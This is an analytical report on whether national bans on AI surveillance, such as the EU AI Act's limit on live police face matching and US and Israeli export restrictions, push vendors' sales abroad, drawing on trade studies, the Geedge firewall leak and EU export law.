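# Where AI surveillance systems are sold after bans at home

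## Kinds of ban, and how to tell whether a sale was displaced

European Union law forbids police, with narrow exceptions, to match the faces of passersby against a list of wanted people in real time. *Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026) reports that software from a Spanish company, Herta Security, does this in railway stations across eastern India.

AI surveillance systems let a government or a company watch, identify or track people on a scale that human observers could not manage. Over the past decade or so, several governments have restricted these systems and the older interception tools sold alongside them. Some forbid their police to use a system, some exclude particular suppliers, and some refuse export licences. Vendors have responded by selling the same product in other countries, moving their offices, finding other kinds of customer, changing their names or closing.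 Most of the reporting on the trade establishes that a product forbidden to police in one country is on sale in another, but it is harder to establish whether the ban caused the sale abroad. Herta, for example, claimed more than 200 clients in 50 countries by 2019, years before the EU rule applied, so the rule cannot explain those sales.

### The products

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how face matching, better known as facial recognition, works in British policing. The software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template and compares the template with others in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system ignores scores below a threshold the operator chooses. In live use, the database is a watchlist, usually of people wanted by the police or the courts, and a score above the threshold alerts officers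 near the camera, who decide what to do. The same technique can be used to search stored footage after a crime, which the EU ban on live matching does not cover. The software is AI in the full sense because developers train it on large collections of face images instead of writing rules for telling faces apart.

Raising the threshold cuts false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past undetected. At a threshold of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, London's Metropolitan Police counted 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one product on video from London streets, where 401 volunteers had walked through the crowd during five police deployments.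 The laboratory ran the software against about 180,000 images and calculated the results for shorter lists on the rule that false alerts grow in proportion to the list. At a threshold that some forces have used, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. With 1,800 images on the list, it would raise a false alert for about one in 57,000 passes by people who were not on it, or roughly two a day in a station with 100,000 daily passers-by. With 18,000 images, the rate would be about one in 5,700, or roughly eighteen a day. The same software may therefore work tolerably in one country and much worse in another.

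Camera analytics look for events in video, such as abnormal movement, or count people and follow the flow of a crowd, without necessarily identifying anyone. Most current products of this kind also use trained models, but the cameras, recorders and cables around them do not, and a customs record of a camera shipment doesn't show what software the cameras will run. Feldstein (2019) faced this problem when compiling an early index of the field for *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. The index covered face recognition, "smart policing" software and safe-city platforms, which connect a city's cameras to a police control room. It left out technology that AI needs to function but that does no surveillance itself. Even so, Feldstein warned, it was hard to tell how much governments were really using algorithms and how much of the AI was just talk.

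Interception equipment takes data from a communications network, often using deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic as well as its address. Spyware secretly takes data from a phone or computer. Neither needs AI to collect data, though an agency may use AI afterwards to transcribe, translate or search it. These tools matter to a study of surveillance AI mainly because governments already license their export, so there is a record of what vendors did when they were refused a licence. The EU has added five categories of these tools to its list of controlled goods since 2013, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. EU law calls them cyber-surveillance items, defined as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Face matching fits that definition poorly because the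 cameras are often in plain view.

### Whom each restriction binds

People speak loosely of a technology being "banned". Four different rules go under that name, and they leave a vendor with very different options.

| Restriction | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What the vendor may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Running a system for certain purposes | Certain users, such as police | Make it, sell it to other customers at home, export it |
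| Supply ban | Placing a product on a market | Anyone who sells there, wherever based | Sell it in other markets |
| Procurement ban | Buying from named suppliers with public money | Public bodies | Sell to private customers, and to governments elsewhere |
| Export control | Sending a product, software or know-how abroad without a licence | Exporters in the country | Sell at home, and abroad under licence |

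Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains both of the first two kinds of ban. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the wording after the changes of July 2026. Systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet may not be placed on the market, put into service for that purpose, or used. For live face matching by police, the article forbids only the use. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, confirms this reading.

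The use ban is also narrower than is often assumed. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, it applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. A shop that matches faces for its own purposes to catch thieves falls outside the ban, although other rules apply to it. Police may still use live matching to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Their country must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases. A vendor of face matching in Europe has therefore lost only law enforcement customers, and only for live matching in public places. Even the Act's supply bans cover only the EU market, which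 AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) calls a dangerous loophole.

Export controls restrict sales abroad. Normally a government publishes a list of controlled products, and exporters need a licence to sell anything on it. Lists lag behind technology, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted products because of what the buyer is likely to do with them. The EU has had one for cyber-surveillance items since 2021. The licensing authority can trigger it by notifying the exporter. Exporters must also tell the authority if their own checks show that the buyer intends to use the product for repression or serious violations of human rights, and the authority then decides whether the export needs a licence. Export controls can also limit what a foreign vendor is able to buy. The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may export US goods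 and technology without a licence, so a camera maker on the list may struggle to buy chips.

The three main cases differ in which sales the restriction took away. The EU restricted use at home but left exports of face matching largely unrestricted. Israel did not restrict domestic sales but shortened the list of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools. Chinese camera makers lost customers because of decisions by foreign governments, above all the United States, while their home market stayed open. Large demand at home tends to make an industry a stronger exporter, because firms that produce in volume can sell more cheaply. Economists call this the home-market effect. Chinese makers' exports to the rest of the world might therefore well have grown regardless of US restrictions.

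### Displacement and substitution

Displacement, in what follows, means sales abroad that would not have happened without the restriction. The displacement rate compares them with the sales that the restriction cost:

displacement rate = (sales abroad after the ban − sales abroad expected without it) ÷ sales lost to the ban

Suppose a firm sells 100 units at home and 50 abroad, and its exports are already growing and would reach 65 without a ban. A ban then ends its home sales, and it later sells 80 units abroad. Displacement is 80 − 65 = 15 units, or 15% of the 100 lost at home. Counting the full rise in exports from 50 to 80 would give a rate of 30%, because it includes 15 units of growth that would have happened without the ban.

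Nobody can observe the 65. If the trend would have reached 75, the rate falls to 5%. If it would have reached 85, the rate is −5%, meaning the ban has reduced the firm's sales abroad as well. This is quite possible, since a vendor that loses its police customers at home loses money for development and a customer to show to foreign buyers. The bottom of the fraction is also an estimate, because the example assumes that home sales would have stayed at 100. If they had been growing as fast as exports, by 30%, the firm would have lost 130 and the rate would be about 11.5%.

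The loss is especially hard to estimate for European face matching. Schmidt and colleagues describe only trials by EU police before the ban, such as one that the German federal police ran with Herta's software at a Berlin station in 2017 and 2018. If that was typical, vendors mainly lost contracts that they had not yet won. They could also still sell to private customers at home. The terms of the formula need adjusting for the other two cases. For a Chinese camera maker, the lost sales are those in the countries that shut it out, and "abroad" means the remaining foreign markets. For an Israeli spyware firm, the lost sales are those to countries for which it can no longer get a licence. A displaced sale might be one that the firm makes to the same customer from an office outside Israel, or an extra sale to a country still on the list.

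The measure comes from climate economics. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to cut emissions, divided by the reduction inside them. CBO's *International Trade and Carbon Leakage* (2013) specifies that this rise includes only emissions that would not otherwise have occurred. The analogy fails in one respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while a face-matching system does more harm where no court supervises the police. A displacement rate that is low when measured in money could still be high when measured in harm.

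Substitution, unlike displacement, concerns the buyer. It happens when a buyer whom one supplier refuses gets an equivalent product from another. Suppose a government refuses licences for sales worth 40, and the disappointed buyers spend 30 on equivalent equipment from other countries. The vendors have lost 40 in sales and displaced none of it, but three quarters of the surveillance still goes ahead. That result may satisfy a government that wants to avoid complicity, but it achieves little for one that wants to protect the people being watched. Substitution is more likely when more suppliers can do the job. Indian railways had at least one option besides Herta. Biometric Update's *NtechLab contracted by Indian Railways to deploy facial recognition at 30 stations* describes a contract with NtechLab, a Russian firm, for stations in Gujarat and Maharashtra. This does not prove that NtechLab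 would have stepped in if Spain had stopped Herta from exporting, but it suggests that the railways could easily have found another supplier.

### Evidence that a ban moved a sale

Timing is the easiest thing to check, though it is better at ruling out displacement than proving it. A sale made before anyone expected a restriction cannot have been caused by it. Herta supplied its first cameras in India around 2014, and the railway contract followed a tender in 2022. The EU ban applied only from February 2025. The 2014 sale was plainly not displaced. The railway contract is slightly less clear, because the European Commission had proposed the ban in 2021 and a prudent vendor might have begun to look elsewhere, but nothing in the account by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that Herta did.

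A sale made after a ban is, by itself, weak evidence of displacement. In January 2026, eleven months after the EU ban took effect, the British government announced that it would buy 40 new vans for live face matching. POST lists the German company Cognitec and the French company Idemia among the main suppliers of face-matching software to UK police. If either firm supplied the vans, its sales outside the EU would rise just after the ban, and a before-and-after comparison would count the whole rise as displacement, even though a British policing plan had caused it.

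Comparison firms offer a way round this. If similar vendors that the ban did not touch raised their foreign sales by 30% over the same years, then 30% is a reasonable guess at how much the restricted vendor's would have grown without the ban, which is where the 65 in the example above might come from. The firms have to be similar in product and in the countries they sell to, and such firms are hard to find because surveillance vendors are few and secretive. The estimate is also distorted if the restricted vendor moves into new markets and takes customers from the comparison firms. Their growth then falls, the expected figure comes out too low, and displacement looks larger than it was. Research on carbon leakage has far better data and still runs into such difficulties, so estimates for spyware are unlikely to be precise. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and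 Paavola, 2026) began with 79 studies and discarded 15 for weaknesses such as badly chosen comparison groups. Among the modelling studies that remained, estimates of the leakage rate ran from −8% to 90%.

Comparing vendors by how much they stood to lose also helps. If a ban pushes sales abroad, foreign sales should rise most for the firms that depended most on the customers it took away, and hardly change for a firm that never sold to police at home. Tender records can add detail that sales totals lack, such as a vendor bidding in a country for the first time a few months after losing its licence to sell in another.

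Companies sometimes state their reasons in annual reports, letters to investors or closure announcements. These statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but they come from interested parties. A firm lobbying against a rule has reason to blame the rule for its departure, and a firm criticized for its foreign customers has reason to deny any connection. A statement is more credible when making it went against the company's interests, or when the company made it before the restriction became controversial. Regional revenue figures for several years before and after the restriction are better evidence still, though small private vendors seldom publish them.

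## Which countries export surveillance AI and which buy it

Customs statistics have no category for artificial intelligence, so they don't show how much face-matching software one country sold to another. Researchers have to rely on what companies and governments announce. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, April 2025 version) uses announcements of deals made between 2008 and 2021 to work out which countries sell surveillance AI, which buy it, and when. Its figures mostly describe the trade before governments began to restrict it. The paper also points to causes of export growth that readers could easily mistake for the effect of a ban, such as demand from the exporter's own police and unrest in the buying country.

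### From an index of countries to a count of deals

For the 2019 Carnegie index, Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. US firms together supplied 32, and NEC of Japan, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14.

Huawei sells surveillance systems known as "safe cities". According to the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, a Chinese package often includes thousands of cameras, software that recognises faces and number plates, and a control room from which police can watch people move around a city in real time. Feldstein noted that Chinese firms often offered soft loans with the equipment, and that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not otherwise have obtained it. Rich democracies were customers too. Huawei's website published safe-city case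 studies from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and in 2017 the company gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system.

The index records only whether a government uses the technology, so light use counts as much as heavy use. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that some of the index's sources described ordinary cameras, including two 2009 installations of simple equipment from Axis, a Swedish maker. IPVM also argued that the ranking of suppliers largely reflected how well they had documented their projects, and Huawei and IBM had published a lot about theirs. Hikvision was selling AI cameras in almost every country, some of them through ordinary online shops, yet the index placed it only one country ahead of NEC. Feldstein accepted several of the corrections and removed the Axis sources.

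Beraja and colleagues rechecked the index's bibliography of about 1,300 items. Software extracted the exporter, importer, company and year from each item, and a research assistant then found that only 313 items described real deals. The team next searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, which added 15,351 sources and brought the count to 1,377 deals. Because Feldstein had been looking for surveillance states, the companies in the index might not have been typical, so the team repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count was 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. A manual check of 206 sources on Google that the software had rejected found two real deals, so the software seems to have missed few.

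Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and US firms 215. The main analysis covers only the hundred largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals. China led this sample with 238 deals, only about 16% of the total, and sold to 83 countries. The United States had 211 deals with 57 countries. In the full count, Germany came second in smart-city deals, with 124 to China's 158.

### What the regressions estimate

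China exports a great deal of everything, so a count of deals cannot show whether it is unusually strong in surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI with 16 categories of other frontier products, such as robots and genomic equipment, for which customs data exist. For every exporter, importer and technology, they recorded whether any trade took place and estimated:

trade = β0 + β1·China + β2·AI + β3·(China × AI) + controls + error

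"Trade" is 1 if the exporter sold the technology to the importer and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the GDP of both countries and the distance between them.

β1 measures how China differs from other exporters in frontier products other than AI, and it came out close to zero, at −0.026. β2 measures how much rarer AI deals are than trade in those products when the exporter is not China. Its value of −0.356 means 35.6 percentage points rarer. β3 captures what is special about Chinese AI, and its value was 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. The gap between AI and other frontier products was thus 47.4 points more favourable to AI for China than for other exporters. The paper describes this as the amount by which China was likelier to export AI than other frontier products, but that comparison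 has to include β2 as well, and −0.356 + 0.474 gives 11.8 points. Either way China stands out, since the coefficient for the United States, the second-largest exporter, was more than ten points lower.

One weakness is that the AI links come from announcements, while all the other links come from customs records. If Chinese firms publicise foreign deals more readily than their competitors, β3 will be too high. The team worried that US firms might keep quiet about sales to autocrats, so it dropped US exports and got a similar figure, 0.494. Dropping US exports would not remove the bias if German or Israeli firms are just as quiet about their sales.

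To study buyers, the team replaced "China" in the equation with the importer's political system. It counted countries scoring at least 7 on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10, as mature democracies and grouped the rest together as autocracies and weak democracies. Countries in the second group were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given frontier product from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, or about 0.5 points. So after allowing for GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI, although they were less likely to buy other advanced technology.

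That is a much weaker claim than the one people usually take from the study, that autocracies buy more surveillance AI. The plain averages show the opposite:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Smart-city deals, all exporters | 14.7 | 6.4 |

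A few heavy buyers pull up the average for mature democracies, whose standard deviation was 32.3. Mature democracies are also richer. Their typical GDP was about three times that of the other group, so relative to the size of their economies they bought less. (The averages multiply out to about 1,320 deals, fewer than the 1,488 in the sample, so the table seems to leave some out.)

China's exports of surveillance AI favored autocracies and weak democracies over mature democracies by 22 points, a lean its other frontier exports did not show. US exports of surveillance AI had no such lean. But Chinese firms made only about a quarter of the recorded deals in autocracies and weak democracies, and US firms made under a tenth. Firms from other countries made the remaining two thirds. A government refused by one supplier would have had many others to ask, so substitution looks easy, though deal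 counts cannot show whether the products were equivalent.

### Sales in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also looked at when governments buy. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports worldwide, and counted about 18.4 million protests, threats, assaults and similar events. Among autocracies and weak democracies, they compared each country's turbulent years with its calmer ones, after removing changes that affected all countries in the same year.

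When unrest in a country was one standard deviation higher, the chance that it made a deal with a Chinese supplier in the same year rose by 7.3 percentage points. With controls for national trends, total trade and GDP, the increase was 9.7 points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest or in the two years after it, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. The 9.7-point estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and the 7.3-point estimate is not significant. Signing a large public contract in the same year as the unrest would also be quick.

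Two further checks support the idea that these governments were buying tools of control. Their imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect more Chinese business in those countries. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that cheap finance explains less of the trade than one might expect from Feldstein's examples. The team concluded that US sales did not follow unrest, but the US estimate was also positive, at 0.110 with a standard error of 0.152, and is too imprecise to establish that US firms behaved differently.

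Unrest in buyer countries can raise a vendor's foreign sales whether or not its own government restricts surveillance AI at home. Anyone comparing exports before and after a ban could therefore mistake purchases prompted by protests for sales the ban pushed abroad.

### What a count of announcements leaves out

The biggest gap in the data is contract value, which Beraja and colleagues knew for only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, which is some evidence that a typical Chinese deal is not unusually small. Still, counting deals gives a national camera network the same weight as a pilot in one town. Hikvision's accounts and the EU's licence figures give the value of sales, but each covers a small part of the trade.

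The paper's category is also loosely defined. Its stated subject is face recognition, but its example deals include a security system that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The count also includes sales to private firms, partly because these firms often act as intermediaries for a government. Including them is reasonable for studying who ends up with the technology, but less suitable for studying a use ban, which removes police customers and leaves private ones.

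Most importantly, the data contain no domestic sales, so they cannot show what a restriction cost a vendor. They are at best a rough basis for estimating the foreign sales the vendor would have made without the restriction. The series also stops in 2021, more than three years before the EU ban applied.

The team did test one kind of restriction, the limits that US companies set on their own sales. Three of the 23 US companies in the data had such policies, the first dating from 2018: Microsoft refused to sell to police departments, IBM ruled out some types of regime, and Google ruled out all governments. If these policies had driven autocracies to Chinese suppliers, China's lean towards such buyers should have appeared only afterwards. It was already present in the deals up to 2017, though it was smaller (17 points instead of 22) and less certain. US exports in those years leaned towards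 mature democracies by 23 points. That lean almost disappeared when the later deals were added, whereas a retreat by US firms from autocratic customers should have strengthened it.

This is evidence against the idea that US self-restraint created China's export pattern, but it is not very strong. The test discards more than half of the deals. Its estimates for China also match those from a separate check, which used only deals from the Carnegie bibliography, to three decimal places. Two different samples are unlikely to produce identical figures, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

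### Safe cities and firewalls since 2021

The evidence for later years is patchier. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the number of countries with AI surveillance from 75 to 97, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the update covers software that monitors social media, which the 2019 paper did not list among its categories.

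The most detailed figures are for Africa. In 2019, Feldstein found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan countries. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts 16 African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology in their everyday operations, mostly through smart-city projects. A study by the Institute of Development Studies found that eleven countries have spent more than $2 billion on systems that recognise faces and track cars, including more than $470 million by Nigeria, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Nyabiage, reporting on the same study for the *South China Morning Post*, writes that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries and that Chinese banks increasingly lent the money.

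The loss of Western markets may not explain these sales, because by 2019 Huawei was already in at least 50 countries and Chinese firms were offering loans. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026) gives the $2 billion as total spending to date, so we can't tell from it whether sales sped up after a particular restriction.

Some exports never appear in press releases. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells equipment for monitoring and censoring a country's internet traffic. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to filter its internet. In September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of internal documents and source code from Geedge and from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu explains in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that much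 of Geedge's technical staff had come from that laboratory. InterSecLab, a research group that helped analyse the files, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth government it could not identify.

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, uses deep packet inspection to classify traffic and to block websites and applications. It can decrypt some encrypted connections, and where it can't, it records who is communicating with what. Most of this interception equipment would not count as AI, but the leak gives an unusually full view of how a surveillance exporter works. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) traces how the equipment was sold to Myanmar's military government, which seized power in February 2021. Geedge ran a pilot there between June and November 2022. According to the documents, its equipment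 was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet companies, with command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw. The documents also list 55 applications to block first, including the messaging service Signal.

Technical work has since confirmed parts of the story. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and found that it has the same quirks in how it handles traffic as the Great Firewall. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million domains from the files and tested which were blocked in several countries. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. These tests show that the censorship is real, but they don't identify whose equipment is responsible.

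Pakistan is the closest example of substitution in the leak. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) found that the country's first national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Sandvine pulled out in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge supplied a more advanced replacement that same year. Amnesty does not attribute Sandvine's departure to a refused licence, so the case shows how quickly a buyer can replace a supplier but leaves open what an export control would have done. The replacement also relied on components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France, so a dataset that assigns each deal to one exporting country cannot record it properly.

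Fang himself says the founders set up Geedge in response to the Chinese government's "go global" policy, which encouraged firms to invest overseas, and nothing suggests that a restriction pushed the company abroad. Geedge was also small. Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* puts its revenue at $11.1 million in 2018 and $18.5 million in 2021, both less than the median value of a Chinese deal in the Beraja data.

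### Why a ban at home can also weaken exports

The home-market effect explains part of China's position. The usual version depends partly on shipping costs, which give firms a reason to produce where demand is largest. Software costs almost nothing to ship but is expensive to train, and a government customer can help by providing data. Chinese police gave contractors access to data such as street-camera video, which the firms could use to improve products for other customers. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won these police contracts developed more new products and became more likely to export.

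Geedge followed a similar path. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes test projects in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* notes that features the company had refined there could then reach foreign governments through software updates.

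Home demand does not fully explain China's lead. Chinese AI firms also received generous subsidies, and Beraja and colleagues consider the home-market effect a likely explanation of their results but do not measure how much of the lead it accounts for. Foreign customers can also supply data. Sheffey and colleagues found large lists of web addresses in the laboratory's files that apparently came from taps on Ethiopian networks, and Global Voices reports that the laboratory's students had access to data about foreign clients' internet users. An exporter that lost its customers at home might therefore replace some of the data they supplied if it already had enough customers abroad.

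If home demand makes exporters stronger, a ban at home weakens them but also gives them a strong reason to find customers abroad. Suppose a vendor spends 60 a year to keep its face-matching software competitive and earns 2 a year from each customer after the cost of serving them. With 20 customers at home and 20 abroad, it earns 80 and keeps 20 after paying for development. If a ban removes the customers at home, its income falls to 40 and it needs ten more customers abroad to break even.

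The vendor may not find new customers abroad. An extra copy of the software costs almost nothing, so the vendor was presumably already selling to every foreign customer it could win, and a ban at home does not create new ones. If it cuts development to 40 to survive, the product falls behind its competitors and some of the 20 foreign customers may leave, which would make displacement negative. The push abroad should be stronger when something limited the vendor's sales before the ban, such as a shortage of engineers to install systems or a factory at full capacity, because each lost sale at home would then free people or equipment for a customer elsewhere.

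Foreign restrictions weaken Chinese vendors less than a ban at home would, because the vendors keep their police customers in China and the data that come with them. The EU ban did apply at home, but European vendors had less to lose. EU police had tried live face matching without becoming regular buyers, so these vendors had never had the large police market that helped their Chinese competitors. There is therefore little reason to expect the EU ban to push many sales abroad or to do much damage to the vendors' exports.

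## Why European law bans uses at home and allows sales abroad

Two EU laws leave European vendors largely free to export live face matching. The AI Act governs systems sold or used inside the Union, so it places few limits on exports. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs exports of goods with both civil and military uses, but legislators wrote its surveillance rules mainly with spyware and network interception in mind, and most face-matching systems probably fall outside its definitions.

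### Which prohibitions bind the seller

When Article 5 of the AI Act began to apply in February 2025, it contained eight prohibitions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that seven of them cover selling a system as well as using it. These seven concern harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, recognising emotions, and sorting people by their biometric data. The eighth, on live face matching by police, covers only use.

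The supply bans are narrow too. The scraping ban covers tools that build databases of faces gathered from the internet or camera footage, but not software that matches faces against a police force's own photographs. The emotion recognition ban covers only workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. In the EU, a company may still sell software marketed as able to read emotions, for example to a market research firm, provided it doesn't offer the software to employers for use on staff or to schools for use on pupils.

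The Act treats live face matching differently because police may still use it in some cases, which they could not do if nobody were allowed to sell it to them. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5, providers should keep a system off the market if customers are reasonably likely to use it in a prohibited way. But that duty seems unlikely to stop a sale of live face matching, since the prohibition does not mention sellers and the customer may have a lawful use in mind.

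A large company that breaks one of the supply bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which probably include many surveillance vendors, the limit is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. In early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the first year of the prohibitions, no authority had announced any action under them.

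The amendments of July 2026 did not change this. They added two prohibitions to Article 5 with effect from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a note from the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes them as bans on apps that undress people in pictures and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. This brings the list from eight prohibitions to ten, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that legislators withdrew nothing already in force.

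### Where the Act stops

Under Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service "in the Union", whether the provider is based there or in another country. The Act's reach depends on where the system goes, so a Chinese company that sells emotion recognition to a school in Lyon breaks the law, while a French company that sells the same software to a school in São Paulo does not.

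The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available for the first time on the Union market, whether as a download, through the cloud or on a disk, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the Union. All seven supply bans therefore apply only within the Union, as does the use ban. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore develop a product in the Union that it could not legally sell there, and sell it only abroad. Other laws, especially data protection rules, would still govern the images it trained the software on.

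However, the Act can reach some systems that nobody sells or uses in Europe. *Recital 22* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the example of a European company that contracts work out to a firm elsewhere, which uses an AI system to do it. The purpose is to stop companies from running a system abroad and using the results in Europe. When a camera in an Indian station sends an alert to Indian police, the result isn't used in Europe. The Act also binds organisations established in the EU that use AI systems themselves, so an EU vendor that ran a prohibited system from its own offices for a foreign client would be in a weaker legal position than one that sold the client a copy.

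### The export ban that Parliament proposed

The European Parliament (2023) tried to close the gap by amending the Commission's draft so that the Act also applied to providers in the EU that sold systems covered by Article 5 outside the EU. It reasoned that a practice Europe considers unacceptable because it damages fundamental rights is equally unacceptable elsewhere. Parliament also wanted a much stricter rule at home, banning live face matching in public places by the police or anyone else, without exceptions.

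The member states' governments had no export ban in their version of the AI Act, and the version they agreed with Parliament in December 2023 has none either. The two sides negotiated in private, so the final text shows that Parliament gave up its proposed ban, but not why or what it received in return.

Amnesty International campaigned for the clause during the talks. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, its adviser Mher Hakobyan accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" for presenting the EU as a leader in trustworthy AI while declining to stop its companies from selling abusive systems abroad. Hakobyan cited surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies used in China's programmes against the Uyghurs, and a Dutch company's cameras used by police in occupied East Jerusalem.

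The principle behind an export ban is stronger than the examples used to support it. If the EU forbids a practice because it violates human rights, the nationality of the person subjected to it should make no difference. But Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit cameras, so an export ban tied to it would not have stopped a sale of ordinary cameras to the police in East Jerusalem.

The case against the clause is partly legal. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the Union to harmonise rules for its internal market, and the European Parliament's amendments kept that basis. Export controls normally rest on the Union's powers over foreign trade, and the EU already had an export control law with a catch-all provision for surveillance. This objection is more about drafting than substance. Legislators can base one law on both powers, and some EU laws forbid companies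 to export what they may not sell at home.

A stronger objection is that Article 5 prohibits practices, and the same product can serve both prohibited and permitted ones. A live matching system is lawful in a German station when a court has approved the search for a kidnapped child. If the EU stopped all exports of such systems, foreign police could not buy them even for that purpose. If it stopped only exports for prohibited purposes, someone would have to find out what each buyer intended, which is what makes the existing catch-all hard to apply.

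Another difficulty is that many buyers could have replaced a European supplier with one from elsewhere. Amnesty would presumably reply that Europe should not take part in the abuse even if someone else will.

These objections are strongest for live face matching. They are much weaker for tools that scrape faces indiscriminately, because Article 5 allows nobody in the EU to buy such a tool, so an exporter cannot claim to be selling something Europeans may lawfully use. Extending the supply bans to exports would have covered those tools but not live face matching, which is legal to sell in the EU. Parliament's clause referred to systems covered by Article 5, so it probably went further, but a court might have had to decide how a ban on using a system applies to someone who only sells it.

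### One face-matching system under the Dual-Use Regulation

Suppose a European company wins a contract to supply live face matching to the railway police of a country outside the EU. Cameras in the stations will send pictures to a server, where the company's software will compare every passer-by with a watchlist. The AI Act does not stop the export, so whether the company needs a licence depends on the Dual-Use Regulation.

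It would certainly need one if the product were on the EU control list, which has more than 1,800 entries. Most of them come from international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. An appendix to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) sets out the entries that deal with surveillance. (The Article 5 in the title belongs to the Dual-Use Regulation, and contains the catch-all. It has nothing to do with Article 5 of the AI Act.) They cover:

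- equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic
- systems that analyse traffic on a national internet backbone
- systems for creating, delivering or controlling software that breaks into devices
- software with which police analyse intercepted communications
- tools for defeating encryption
- forensic tools that extract data from a seized phone

None of these entries describes software that recognises faces on camera, so the company has to turn to the catch-all.

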